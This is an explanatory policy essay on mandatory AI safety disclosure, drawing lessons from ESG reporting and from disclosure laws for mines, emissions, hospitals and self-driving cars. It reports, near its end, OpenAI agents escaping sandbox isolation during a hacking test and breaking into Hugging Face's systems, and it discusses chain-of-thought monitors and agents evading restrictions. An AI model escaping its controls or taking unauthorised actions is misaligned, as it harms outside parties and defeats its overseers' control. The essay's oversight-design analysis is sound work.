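One recommendation comes close to a metric. It would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to the news outlet CalMatters. It responds to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations would also let the state cap this practice, and a cap is hard to enforce unless companies and officials agree on what to measure.

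The definition would need to specify whether the agents' share of computing power includes the experiments they launch. Suppose a company's agents use 2% of its computing power to plan experiments and write the code, and the experiments they launch, including trial runs of new models, use another 58%. The company could truthfully report either 2% or 60%. The larger figure seems more relevant to a cap, because it reflects how much of the research the agents direct. To learn whether a person approved the experiments, the state would also need something like the share of agent-launched runs that staff reviewed beforehand.

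In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, brought a similar idea to Washington by proposing that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, writes that this would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in development while a task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers. A company's description could include the tasks it hands over to AI and the points at which people intervene, which a total for computing power leaves out. But descriptions alone would have the same weakness as the state laws, because each company could choose its own terms. Publishing a description alongside California's figure would be more informative than publishing either alone.

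Neither proposal is law. California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". It is unclear from this promise whether he would also push for disclosure of computing power.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with some members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models, and outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review them regularly. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic would be subject to these rules and has an obvious interest in facing one set instead of several. The bill is an early draft and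 one of several competing proposals, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If a state adopted its own metrics in 2027, a federal law that required no metrics could still override them.

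## How ESG reporting ties policies to figures

The AI laws standardise the headings of a company's report but not its figures. Rules on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting standardise some figures too. Many large companies in the European Union must publish ESG reports, which cover matters such as pollution, working conditions and bribery. On some topics, companies must attach figures to their policies, using units and calculation methods set by the rules.

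### The four-part structure

Most of the main ESG standards ask for the same four things:

- governance, meaning who in the company is responsible for the matter;
- strategy, meaning how the matter affects the business and its plans;
- risk management, meaning how the company finds and handles the risks;
- metrics and targets, meaning what it measures and what it aims for.

The structure comes from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which published its recommendations in 2017. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, created the task force so investors could see how exposed companies were to climate change. Most AI safety frameworks contain plenty on governance and risk management but very little on metrics and targets.

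In 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees widely used international accounting rules, created a board to write a global baseline for sustainability reporting. An annex to the Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) describes how the board built on the task force and several other investor initiatives. The board's standards IFRS S1, on sustainability risks in general, and IFRS S2, on climate, both keep the four parts. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) also keep them, but widen the third to include the company's effects on other people.

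Two other sets of standards work alongside these. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) Standards arrange similar content slightly differently. The SASB Standards list a few topics and metrics for each of 77 industries, and companies using IFRS S1 must consider them.

| Standard | Main readers | Effects that count |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS S1 and S2 | Investors and lenders | On the company's finances |
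| SASB | Investors | On the company's finances |
| GRI | Civil society, governments, academics | On the economy, the environment and people |
| ESRS | All of the above | Either kind |

None of the four has a topic on AI. The European standards are the most useful to study because they have legal force and cover both kinds of effect. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) replaced them with a shorter version on 3 July 2026. Companies must use the new version from the 2027 financial year and may use it for 2026. The new version follows a draft by EFRAG, the association that advises the Commission on reporting. That draft cut the number of mandatory datapoints (single items of information) by 61%.

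### One topic, from policy to result

EFRAG's *ESRS 2* (2026) sets out how companies report each step from policy to result. For each important topic, a company describes its policy and what the policy leaves out. It lists the main actions it took that year and those it plans, with their timing and expected outcomes. For each metric, it gives the unit, calculation method and significant assumptions. It also discloses any measurable, time-bound targets it has set and its progress towards them. If it has no policy, action or target on an important topic, it must say so.

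Take workplace safety at an invented manufacturer:

1. **Policy.** The company will guard every dangerous machine and train everyone who works near one.
2. **Action.** It will fit guards to 140 presses by the end of 2029, at a cost of €2 million.
3. **Metric.** It will report its rate of recordable injuries, which are roughly those that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work.
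4. **Target.** It will halve the rate between 2027 and 2031, from 3.0 to 1.5.
5. **Progress.** Each year it will compare the rate with that of 2027, the base year.

The usual American formula for the rate is:

recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 3.0 means roughly three injuries per hundred full-time workers. EFRAG's *ESRS S1* (2026), the European standard on a company's own workforce, multiplies by a million hours instead of 200,000, so the same injury record produces a rate five times as large.

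| Year | Injuries | Hours worked | Rate per 200,000 hours | Rate per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (base year) | 36 | 2,400,000 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| 2028 | 40 | 3,200,000 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 2029 | 56 | 3,500,000 | 3.2 | 16.0 |

In 2028 the number of injuries rose, but hours worked rose by a third, so the injury rate fell. A steady decline towards the target would have brought the rate to about 2.6, so the company was slightly ahead. In 2029 the rate was higher than at the start. The policy was identical in all three years, so somebody who read only the policy would not have known that the rate had changed.

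Under the European standard, companies also report the share of their workforce covered by their safety management system. This is an implementation metric, while the injury rate is an outcome metric. Suppose coverage fell from 100% to 71% in 2029 because the company had bought a plant that was not yet in the system. The older plants had 30 injuries in 2.5 million hours, a rate of 2.4, and the new one had 26 in a million hours, a rate of 5.2. The combined rate of 3.2 hides the continued improvement at the older plants and the danger at the new one. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), which sets out the general rules, forbids combining figures in a way that obscures important information, so the company might have to publish the two rates separately.

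The injury rate counts a cut that needs stitches the same as an amputation, which is one reason to include deaths and days lost too, as the European standard does. A company can also lower its rate by discouraging workers from reporting injuries.

A company can report a bad rate without breaking the European standards, which "do not mandate behaviour" beyond reporting itself. California's SB 53, by contrast, binds a large developer to its safety framework but requires no figures. A law could require developers both to follow their frameworks and to publish figures. Evidence from other industries bears on whether publishing figures also leads companies to improve.

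### Comparing and correcting figures

The European standards require information to be comparable from year to year and between companies. A company that devises its own measure for a topic the standards don't cover must consider how comparable that measure is with those used by other companies in its sector.

Even injury rates are not perfectly comparable. Where national law defines a work accident differently from the European standard, a company may use the national definition if it discloses this. Two equally safe factories in different countries could therefore report different rates.

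Companies also sometimes have to restate earlier figures after finding an error or changing their method. Suppose the manufacturer discovers in 2029 that one plant failed to log six injuries in 2027. The base-year rate rises from 3.0 to 3.5. The 2029 rate of 3.2 now looks like an improvement on the base year instead of a deterioration, although the correction did not make the factories any safer. If the company defined its target as a 50% cut, the 2031 goal also rises from 1.5 to 1.75, which is easier to meet.

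When a company corrects a published figure, readers need to see the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change, even if the correction is honest. European ESG reporting rules require companies to disclose adjustments to earlier figures and errors in past reports.

AI developers would need a similar rule because they change their monitoring tools often. A better monitor catches more unauthorised actions by agents, so the reported rate may rise even if the agents' behaviour has not changed. A developer that had kept last year's logs could show the size of this effect by running the new monitor on a sample of them.

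### How a company can leave a figure out

Materiality is the most important filter in ESG reporting. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decision, so what counts as material depends on the reader. Under financial materiality, the reader is an investor or lender, and a risk is material if it could significantly affect the company's finances. Impact materiality covers the company's effects on people and the environment, even if they never cost the company money.

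Companies using the European standards must apply both tests, and a topic is reportable if it meets either one. They judge a possible harm by its likelihood and its severity, which depends on how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether it could be undone. For possible harm to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood.

When a company assesses a possible harm, it may take into account only safeguards that it has already implemented and can reasonably assume to be effective. EFRAG's text excludes any policy that still depends on future action. This rule would be especially useful for AI, because it would prevent a developer from classifying a risk as minor on the basis of stronger controls that it has only promised, in its safety framework, to add once a model crosses some threshold.

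But the company makes these judgements itself. Suppose the share of agent sessions that a developer monitors falls from 95% to 60% in a year, with no known harm. Agents bring in 3% of its revenue, so its managers conclude that investors wouldn't care about the figure. They would have a weaker case for dismissing the figure on grounds of impact, because an unmonitored agent could do serious damage. But they might still argue that the damage is unlikely and that the figure would change nobody's decision.

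Managers who conclude that a figure is immaterial would have to keep it out of the main disclosures. The earlier draft said that a company was not required to report immaterial information. The Commission changed this to "shall not", with an exception for clearly marked supplementary information. The managers would have to describe how they assess materiality in general, but not explain why this figure is missing. Only a company that considers the whole topic of climate change immaterial must explain why. An auditor could still object, though one purpose of the revision was to stop auditors from encouraging companies to report more than they need to.

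The rules are stricter about some other omissions. A company may, for instance, leave part of its operations out of a metric because it lacks reliable data, or withhold information that would seriously prejudice its commercial position, but it must disclose that it has used such an exemption. It often doesn't have to disclose an omission when it has the data but considers it unimportant.

A materiality filter makes sense in ESG reporting because the same standards apply to banks and steelworks, and a report containing every figure would be expensive to write and hard to read. EFRAG estimated that its shorter draft would save companies about 34% of their reporting costs over five years, although the Commission made further changes before adopting it. These reasons apply less to frontier AI, which has only a handful of large developers. Their businesses are similar enough that a regulator could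 decide once which figures matter and require every developer to report them. Companies could then use materiality to add figures, but not to omit required ones.

### Attempts to extend ESG reporting to AI

In July 2026 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, published a draft that adapts ESG reporting to AI. The draft is for any company that develops or uses AI, not only frontier developers. Its ten recommended disclosures use the same four headings as the European standards, though a company can arrange its report differently.

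Three of the ten concern metrics and targets. A company would explain how it tracks whether its approach to AI is working, which metrics it uses and what goals it has set. It would also explain how metrics, audit findings and incident data feed back into governance. Under risk management, the draft suggests that companies describe their incident reporting systems and the thresholds that trigger board attention, executive intervention or public disclosure.

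The draft lists AI incident reports among its examples of both metrics and goals, but it doesn't define an incident or give a denominator for calculating a rate. A company could follow the recommendations by reporting only the number of incidents.

The Partnership on AI says the draft creates no new reporting standard or requirement. But the European standards already require a company to write its own disclosures on any material topic that the standards don't cover in enough detail. An AI developer subject to those rules may therefore already have to report on AI, and the draft suggests what to include. The company would still decide whether AI was material and which metrics to use.

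The draft also warns that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many of AI's effects "are not suited to numeric measurement". This is persuasive for effects such as job quality, where an average could hide most of what matters. Like Microsoft's argument about thresholds, it applies less to things a company can count in its own records. The Partnership on AI still accepts figures, saying that readers often find them most useful alongside an explanation, and the European standards treat them the same way.

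A table at the end of the draft rates how much each audience uses each kind of document. Incident reports get the top rating for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but only "limited" for investors and civil society. If that is right, an annual report written mainly for investors is a poor place for AI incidents. Choosing what to report by its relevance to investors' decisions would tend to exclude incidents, and any included could reach the people who need them many months late.

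Investors had tried asking companies directly for this information. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, developed with the fund manager Alphinity. The framework includes a set of AI uses with their environmental and social effects, ten indicators of how a company governs AI, and a more detailed assessment of particular risks. Investors can work through these before meeting a company's managers.

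The team interviewed 28 companies in 2023 to develop the framework. Of the companies it invited, 34% declined, some because they had done little with AI and others because they considered the subject market-sensitive. Lee and colleagues note that companies seldom publish metrics on responsible AI, so investors struggle to judge performance or learn what good practice looks like. Better questions can improve an investor's conversation with a willing company, but they do little about companies that won't take part, and a legal duty works better for those.

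### Whether AI safety has comparable units

One objection to copying ESG reporting is that its best figures use agreed units, and AI safety has few of these. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every country, and an hour of work is nearly the same. But an agent session might be a single short task or a day's work, and developers may disagree about which actions count as unauthorised.

The choice of unit can change how developers compare. Suppose two developers each report 0.3 unauthorised actions per thousand agent sessions, but the first developer's sessions last two minutes on average and the second's last two hours. Per thousand hours of agent activity, the first has 9 unauthorised actions and the second has 0.15, a sixtyfold difference.

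Supporters of mandatory metrics can reply that companies and regulators developed the ESG measures over years of reporting. Before the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, many American employers counted disabling injuries per million hours worked under a voluntary standard. The federal government then set common rules on which injuries to record, and the rate per 200,000 hours came into use. Carbon accounting also needed rules for assigning emissions to companies, in addition to a unit, the tonne. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a joint project of business and environmental groups, set out those rules in 2001.

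That work is unfinished. The revised European standards let companies set their reporting boundary by counting either the plants they operate or only those they control financially. If a company operates a plant that emits 500,000 tonnes a year but a partner controls the plant financially, the company would report all 500,000 tonnes under the first method and none under the second. Investors use carbon figures anyway, and the choice of method causes fewer problems when the company discloses it. An AI regulator could likewise start with a rough definition of a session, require companies to publish their average session length, and refine the definition later.

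The reply is right that agreement doesn't have to come first, but it understates two differences. An injured worker usually knows about the injury, whereas an agent may take an unauthorised action without anyone noticing. Agents are also changing much faster than factory work. The European Commission adopted its first set of sustainability reporting standards in July 2023 and the revision three years later. On that timetable, a metric designed for one generation of agents would still be in force several generations later.

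Of the measures in the safety example, the share of the workforce that the safety system covers may carry over best to AI, although it is the least prominent. The equivalent for an AI developer is the share of agent sessions it monitors, which doesn't require agreement on what counts as harm. But a company could monitor thousands of short sessions and ignore the few long ones, in which an agent has the most time to cause trouble. Reporting the share of agent hours monitored as well would reveal this.

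## What mandatory disclosure has changed in other industries

Researchers have found improvements in American mines, and in factories in North America and Europe, after some laws required companies to publish a figure but not to improve it. Other disclosure laws produced empty statements, or improved the published figure while making something else worse.

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares companies covered by a new law with similar companies outside it, before and after the law took effect. In a hypothetical example, injuries fall from 100 a year to 80 at covered mines and from 100 to 92 at other mines. Injuries at the covered mines would presumably have fallen to 92 without the law, so researchers attribute the further drop from 92 to 80, or 13%, to the law. The estimate is wrong if something else affected the two groups differently at the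 same time.

### Mine safety

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration has posted its inspectors' findings online since 2000, but outsiders had to add up the records of separate mines to judge the company that owned them. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include these records in their financial reports. These owners must also announce any imminent danger order, which is more serious than an ordinary citation, within four business days.

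*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by companies that report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Safety improved at the mines covered by the law, even though the information it required companies to disclose was already public. The 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, estimated that citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines.

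Investors seem to have been part of the reason for the improvement. A company's shares fell by 0.41% on average when it announced an imminent danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment. The improvement also reduced output per hour worked at covered coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Congress passed the law months after an accident at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, and public anger may have put more pressure on companies with shareholders. Christensen and colleagues tested this possibility by looking at a 2006 mine safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups responded to that law in the same way, which makes anger alone a less likely explanation. But the study measures ordinary injuries, which are common enough to count. It can't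 show whether disclosure prevented another disaster like Upper Big Branch, which is closer to the harms that AI safety frameworks cover.

### Greenhouse gas emissions

Since 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Much of this information was already public, because large industrial sites in Europe report to an emissions register. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used that register to compare the sites of UK companies with those of companies listed elsewhere in Europe. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

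Only 24 companies in the sample were subject to the law, and the gap closed after about two years. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, found a cut of about 16% under the same law, but they relied on figures that companies had volunteered and on estimates by private data firms. Downar and colleagues used verified figures from the register, so their smaller estimate seems more reliable.

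The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program collects emissions data from individual facilities, in many cases down to a single boiler or furnace. Facilities began measuring in 2010, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not publish the figures until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared these facilities with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing for years. After the EPA published the figures, the US facilities' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to those of the Canadian facilities.

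Tomar found no significant fall in emissions while facilities measured them and reported them only to the EPA. The EPA was collecting data for possible future rules and had no limits to enforce. This result is weaker than the main one because he had to estimate what facilities emitted before 2010. It still matters for AI because some of the reports that California and the EU require go only to officials. Confidential reports may do little to change a company's conduct unless the regulator acts on them.

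The fall also had a different cause from the one in mining. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. Facilities seem to have used the figures to compare themselves with their competitors. Facilities that emitted more per unit of output than their peers later made larger cuts, and this pattern appeared only when he calculated the gap from data that managers could have seen at the time. Cuts were also larger in states whose senators favoured climate legislation, which suggests that companies feared stricter rules.

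Canadian sites made up only a tenth of the sample, and cheap shale gas was changing American industry in the same years. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices, but such adjustments are rarely perfect. He also excluded power plants, where disclosure had a less desirable effect.

Only facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year have to report. Yang, Muller and Liang found that power plants above that threshold cut their emission rates by 7%. However, companies that owned plants both above and below it shifted emissions to the exempt ones, and the reduction disappeared company-wide. *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the rise at some small exempt plants at 25% or more.

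An AI developer that had to report monitoring figures only for its released models could similarly run its riskiest work on internal models and still show an excellent record. A disclosure rule would have to cover internal use to prevent this.

### Empty statements and worse outcomes

Since 2012, France has required companies with more than 500 employees to report their emissions and their plans for reducing them, including targets and actions. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) looked for the reports of 2,124 private companies. Only 53% had filed one at any point between 2014 and 2021, and companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file. About three-quarters of the plans for direct emissions contained no figures, and only 2% of companies mentioned an external audit.

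The fine for not filing was €1,500 until 2019, and Bourveau and colleagues found no sign that anyone was actively enforcing the law. Companies whose plans contained figures later made larger cuts. The figures may not have caused those cuts, because only a small group of companies filed the two reports needed for the comparison, and they were probably the most committed to begin with.

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires even less. Companies with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The act suggests topics but requires none, and a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. A 2019 independent review for the government estimated that about 40% of eligible companies were ignoring the duty, and criticised others for treating it as a box-ticking exercise. The statements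 contain no common figure to track, so nobody can tell how much slavery they have prevented.

Publishing precise figures can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere. It found that surgeons had shifted towards operating on healthier people, sicker patients fared worse, and costs rose. It concluded that these report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the few years it covered.

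Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see risks that aren't in the records. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients whose records show the same risk, but the surgeons can tell that half have a 2% risk of dying and half have a 10% risk. If they operate on everyone, about 12 patients die, a rate of 6%. If they turn away 50 of the high-risk patients, about 7 of the remaining 150 die, and the rate falls to 4.7% without any improvement in care.

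A developer could lower its rate of unauthorised actions in the same way, by adding thousands of short, easy agent sessions to the total. Reporting separate rates for easy and difficult work would make this harder.

Companies can also improve a reported figure by neglecting an unreported one. *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure* (Jiang, Kang and Liang, 2024) studied Chinese companies during a national campaign against poverty. Those that had to disclose their contributions gave more than other companies, but they also polluted more. The increase in pollution was greater among companies that were short of money or faced more competition. Frontier developers compete intensely, so a regulator that demanded figures on biological misuse alone might draw safety staff away from cybersecurity.

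### Two ways of counting self-driving car failures

Under California's rules for testing self-driving cars, companies had to report a number but decided for themselves what went into it. From the mid-2010s, companies testing on public roads had to file yearly counts of the miles they had driven and of disengagements, which were moments when the technology failed or when safety required the human driver to take over. Companies used their own judgement about which takeovers safety had required, and some replayed the event in a simulator to decide.

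In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu listed 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, listed 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Few engineers would have concluded that Baidu had the better system, because the companies drove on different roads and counted different things, and with only 6 events, chance alone could explain the gap. The measure also gave test drivers an incentive to hesitate before taking control, which regulators should want to avoid.

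Since 2021 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, with the shortest deadlines for serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital. A company has little freedom to decide whether a crash took place, and other people usually know about it. When a Cruise automated vehicle dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, the company left the dragging out of its first reports. NHTSA found out, and Cruise agreed the following year to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

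The federal order improves on California's inconsistent count of events, but unlike California, it doesn't collect the miles that each company drives. Anyone who wants a crash rate must get the mileage elsewhere, for instance from companies that volunteer it.

Some AI incidents resemble crashes. If an agent breaks into a customer's database, the customer may well discover it, and the developer can't easily claim that it doesn't count as an incident. An agent's attempt to get around its restrictions inside the developer's own network is more like a disengagement, because the developer decides whether it counts and may be the only one that knows about it. Figures on internal events therefore need tighter definitions and more outside checking than reports of harm to others.

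### What separates the successes from the failures

Four conditions recur in these cases. The disclosed figure has a standard unit, some reader can act on it, a bad figure hurts the company, and someone outside the company can check the figure.

| Disclosure | Standard unit | Reader able to act | Cost of a bad figure | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mine safety | Inspectors' citations | Investors | Lower share price | Federal inspections | 13% fewer injuries |
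| UK emissions | Tonnes | Investors, customers, staff | Reputation | Verified site data | About 8% lower, then fading |
| US emissions | Tonnes | Competing facilities, legislators | Fear of new laws | Automated checks by the EPA | 7.9% lower in industry; moved elsewhere in power |
| French climate reports | Tonnes, by varying methods | Unclear | Very small fine | Rare | Only 53% of companies filed |
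| UK modern slavery statements | None | Campaigners, buyers | Little | None required | Many missing or uninformative |
| Hospital report cards | Adjusted death rate | Patients, referring doctors | Lost patients and reputation | State health agencies | Sicker patients worse off |
| California disengagements | Defined by each company | Press, officials | Reputation | Little | Companies not comparable |

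The hospital report cards met all four conditions and still did harm, so the conditions are not enough. The disclosed figure must also be hard for a company to improve without improving safety.

Frontier AI mostly lacks a standard unit for disclosure. Inspectors issued the citations in the mining study under federal rules, but no official visits AI developers to count violations. Measures of coverage, such as the share of agent hours monitored, are the closest to a standard unit. A regulator could also copy the crash order and define incidents by consequences that outsiders can see.

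Several groups could act on published AI safety figures, though it is uncertain whether they would. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors would reward safer developers if disclosures were standardised. They cite examples from other fields, such as property owners who fitted new roofs after their premiums rose. But they acknowledge that many industries now build on the same few AI models, so one fault could cause losses across those industries at once, which is hard to insure. Competitors may be more likely to act, because a safety team that learned a rival monitors 98% of its agent hours would have a strong argument for a bigger budget. This works only if the published figures are detailed, and developers have commercial reasons to keep them vague.

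At present, a bad safety figure would embarrass a developer and perhaps lose it some customers, but no state law penalizes a developer for the figure itself. The fear of stricter rules, which seems to have influenced American factories, is probably strong in AI after California's November recommendations. But harsher consequences for a bad figure also add to the pressure to measure leniently that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

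Outside checks are the condition most likely to improve. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and outside evaluation is already the default in the EU. These checks will still be limited compared with those in mining, where federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year. The US emissions programme worked without independent verification, but a plant can calculate much of its emissions from the fuel it burns. AI developers have no comparable record for working out which unauthorised actions their monitors missed.

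In *Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* (2021), a review of the wider research, Christensen, Hail and Leuz concluded that companies tend to change their conduct when they must report on it, though the benefits may not exceed the costs, and that standards need enforcement to have much effect. Citing this review, Bourveau and colleagues write that very little is known about how to design a mandate that achieves its goals, particularly for private companies. Even these cautious conclusions may be too favourable for AI, because the best studies come from fields that already had a workable unit of measurement. Researchers can measure the effect of a disclosure law only where good data exist from before and after it.

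### Boilerplate and cost

Critics say mandatory disclosure produces boilerplate that lawyers can reuse every year, and costs money without making anyone safer. Experience with the French and British laws supports the first point. Both called for companies to describe their efforts, and many companies wrote little or nothing. California's SB 53 is stricter than the Modern Slavery Act but also lets companies write in general phrases.

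This is a good argument against requiring only descriptions, but a much weaker one against requiring figures. A mine owner couldn't use standard phrases to hide how many citations it had received, because the number had to match the inspectors' records.

Critics' objections about cost have less support. When the EPA proposed its reporting programme, it received 766 letters about the largest category of emissions, and Tomar reports that the vast majority came from manufacturers who considered the requirements excessive. Yet neither he nor Downar and colleagues found a significant change in companies' gross margins after disclosure began. The SEC expected the mine reports to cost little because companies could copy the data from a government website. Lost productivity was the larger cost in mining, and at least part of that loss probably came from making the mines safer.

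AI developers have no government website from which to copy their figures, so they would have to produce them themselves. They can easily count monitored sessions from their own logs, but deciding whether thousands of flagged actions were unauthorised takes skilled people who might otherwise be fixing the problem. The EPA dealt with a similar difficulty by matching the measurement method to the size of the emissions source. Smaller units can estimate emissions from the fuel they use, while the strictest method requires continuous monitoring equipment that costs between $25,000 and $75,000. A regulator could likewise let smaller developers review a sample of flagged actions and ask the largest to review them all.

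### Whether disclosure takes the place of stronger rules

The other objection, a political one, is that legislators who have passed a disclosure law can say they have dealt with the problem, and companies can offer transparency to avoid limits on what they do. The mining law gives this some support. After Upper Big Branch, Congress could have paid for more inspections or raised the fines, but it turned to financial reporting.

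The American emissions programme is a more complicated case. Congress funded it largely to gather data for future climate rules, including a possible price on carbon. Support for a carbon price then collapsed, and only the reporting programme remained. Tomar lists several explanations for the collapse, including high unemployment, industry lobbying and the Senate's refusal to vote on a bill, but does not list the existence of the reporting programme.

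His findings also suggest that disclosure and stronger rules support each other. If factories cut emissions partly because they expected legislation, a disclosure law that ruled out further legislation would lose some of its effect. This counts against any federal AI bill that requires transparency in exchange for a long ban on other rules. It also favours disclosure laws that set a next step, such as requiring legislators to consider binding limits once three years of figures are available.

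Disclosure duties may be no easier to keep in place than stronger rules. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 categories of emission source, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). It has not made a final decision, but has twice postponed the deadline for the 2025 figures, now March 2027. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* reports that two environmental groups sued over the second delay in October 2026, and that several states are expanding their own programmes. Even a temporary gap in the federal figures would make it harder to tell whether emissions were still falling.

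## Turning a written commitment into a metric

No frontier AI law yet defines a safety metric that every developer must calculate in the same way, so a regulator who wants one has to define it. The definition should lead two people working separately from the same records to the same number. It should also make it hard for the company to improve the number without improving safety, which the hospital report cards failed to do.

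### Eight decisions

A metric starts from a sentence that the company has already published. Whoever writes the definition has eight decisions to make:

1. Choose the commitment, and copy it with its date and version. Good candidates concern a safeguard whose failure would matter and whose use leaves records. The Partnership on AI suggests asking which metrics inform a company's executives and board, and those cost little extra to publish.
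2. Name what to count, with a rule for borderline cases.
3. Fix the denominator. It should include everything the commitment covers, so that a company can't leave out an activity because it failed to monitor it.
4. Fix the period. A quarter is short enough to reveal a decline while there is still time to act on it.
5. Name the data source. The total number of sessions should come from a different system than the number of monitored ones, because a monitor keeps no record of sessions it never saw.
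6. Set a threshold for action: the value at which the company must respond, what it must do and how soon.
7. Say who computes the figure. Staff who run the safeguard, or who answer for the release date, have a reason to be generous.
8. Say when the company must restate earlier figures. A new monitor, a new definition or a gap in the logs should trigger a recalculation, with the old figure left on view.

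### Risk indicators and control indicators

The threshold for action is the hardest of these to justify, because somebody has to explain why 90% is enough and 85% is not. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) derives thresholds from the amount of risk a developer is prepared to accept. This SaferAI work is the source of the paired indicators that Stelling and colleagues recommend.

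A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. It can also track real-world conditions, such as how often criminals use AI models. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the number of jailbroken interactions per month. In an example that Campos and colleagues label fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

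Fixing any two of the accepted risk and the two thresholds determines the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer accepts a 1% chance per year that its model enables a major cyberattack. Experts estimate that a model scoring 60% on a hacking test would have a 20% chance of enabling such an attack if it had no safeguards. If safeguards reduce the chance in proportion to the share of attempts they stop, they must stop 95%, because 20% × 0.05 = 1%. For a model scoring 80%, the experts put the chance without safeguards at 50%, so the safeguards must stop 98%. A developer whose safeguards stop 97% could go ahead with the weaker model, at a risk of 0.6%. The risk would be 1.5% with the stronger model, and the SaferAI framework would require the developer to halt development until its safeguards improved.

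The calculation depends on the accuracy of the experts' estimate. If the true unprotected chance for the weaker model were 40%, safeguards that stopped 95% of attempts would leave a risk of 2%, twice what the developer had accepted. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links between capability and risk are hard to establish with current methods, and Stelling and colleagues recommend a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A regulator could still require developers to publish each pair of thresholds and their reasoning, so that outside experts could dispute particular estimates.

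Campos and colleagues also want developers to repeat the measurements during training and after release, since people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a finished model. Each developer would keep a register that lists, for every risk, a named owner, the current values of both indicators and a plan of action. This register would contain much of the material needed for a disclosure.

### Monitoring every agent that has tools

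In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, includes expanded chain-of-thought monitoring among its remedies. A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it acts. An automated monitor examines this text and the model's actions for signs of deception, sabotage or data theft. OpenAI says it aims to cover "all workloads where the model is connected to tools".

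The word "all" sets a target of 100%, but the commitment does not define what counts as a workload or as covering one. The table turns the commitment into a metric, and everything in it except the commitment itself is invented.

| Decision | Definition |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Monitor all workloads where the model has tools (OpenAI, August 2026) |
| What to count | Agent sessions in which a monitor read the available reasoning and every tool action within an hour |
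| Denominator | All agent sessions with at least one tool, in training, evaluation and staff use |
| Period | Each calendar quarter |
| Data source | Monitoring logs for the sessions covered; computing-cluster records for the total |
| Threshold for action | If coverage of any category falls below 90%, start no new sessions in it until the gap is closed |
| Who computes it | Internal audit |
| Restatement | The last four quarters, after any change of definition or discovery of missing logs |

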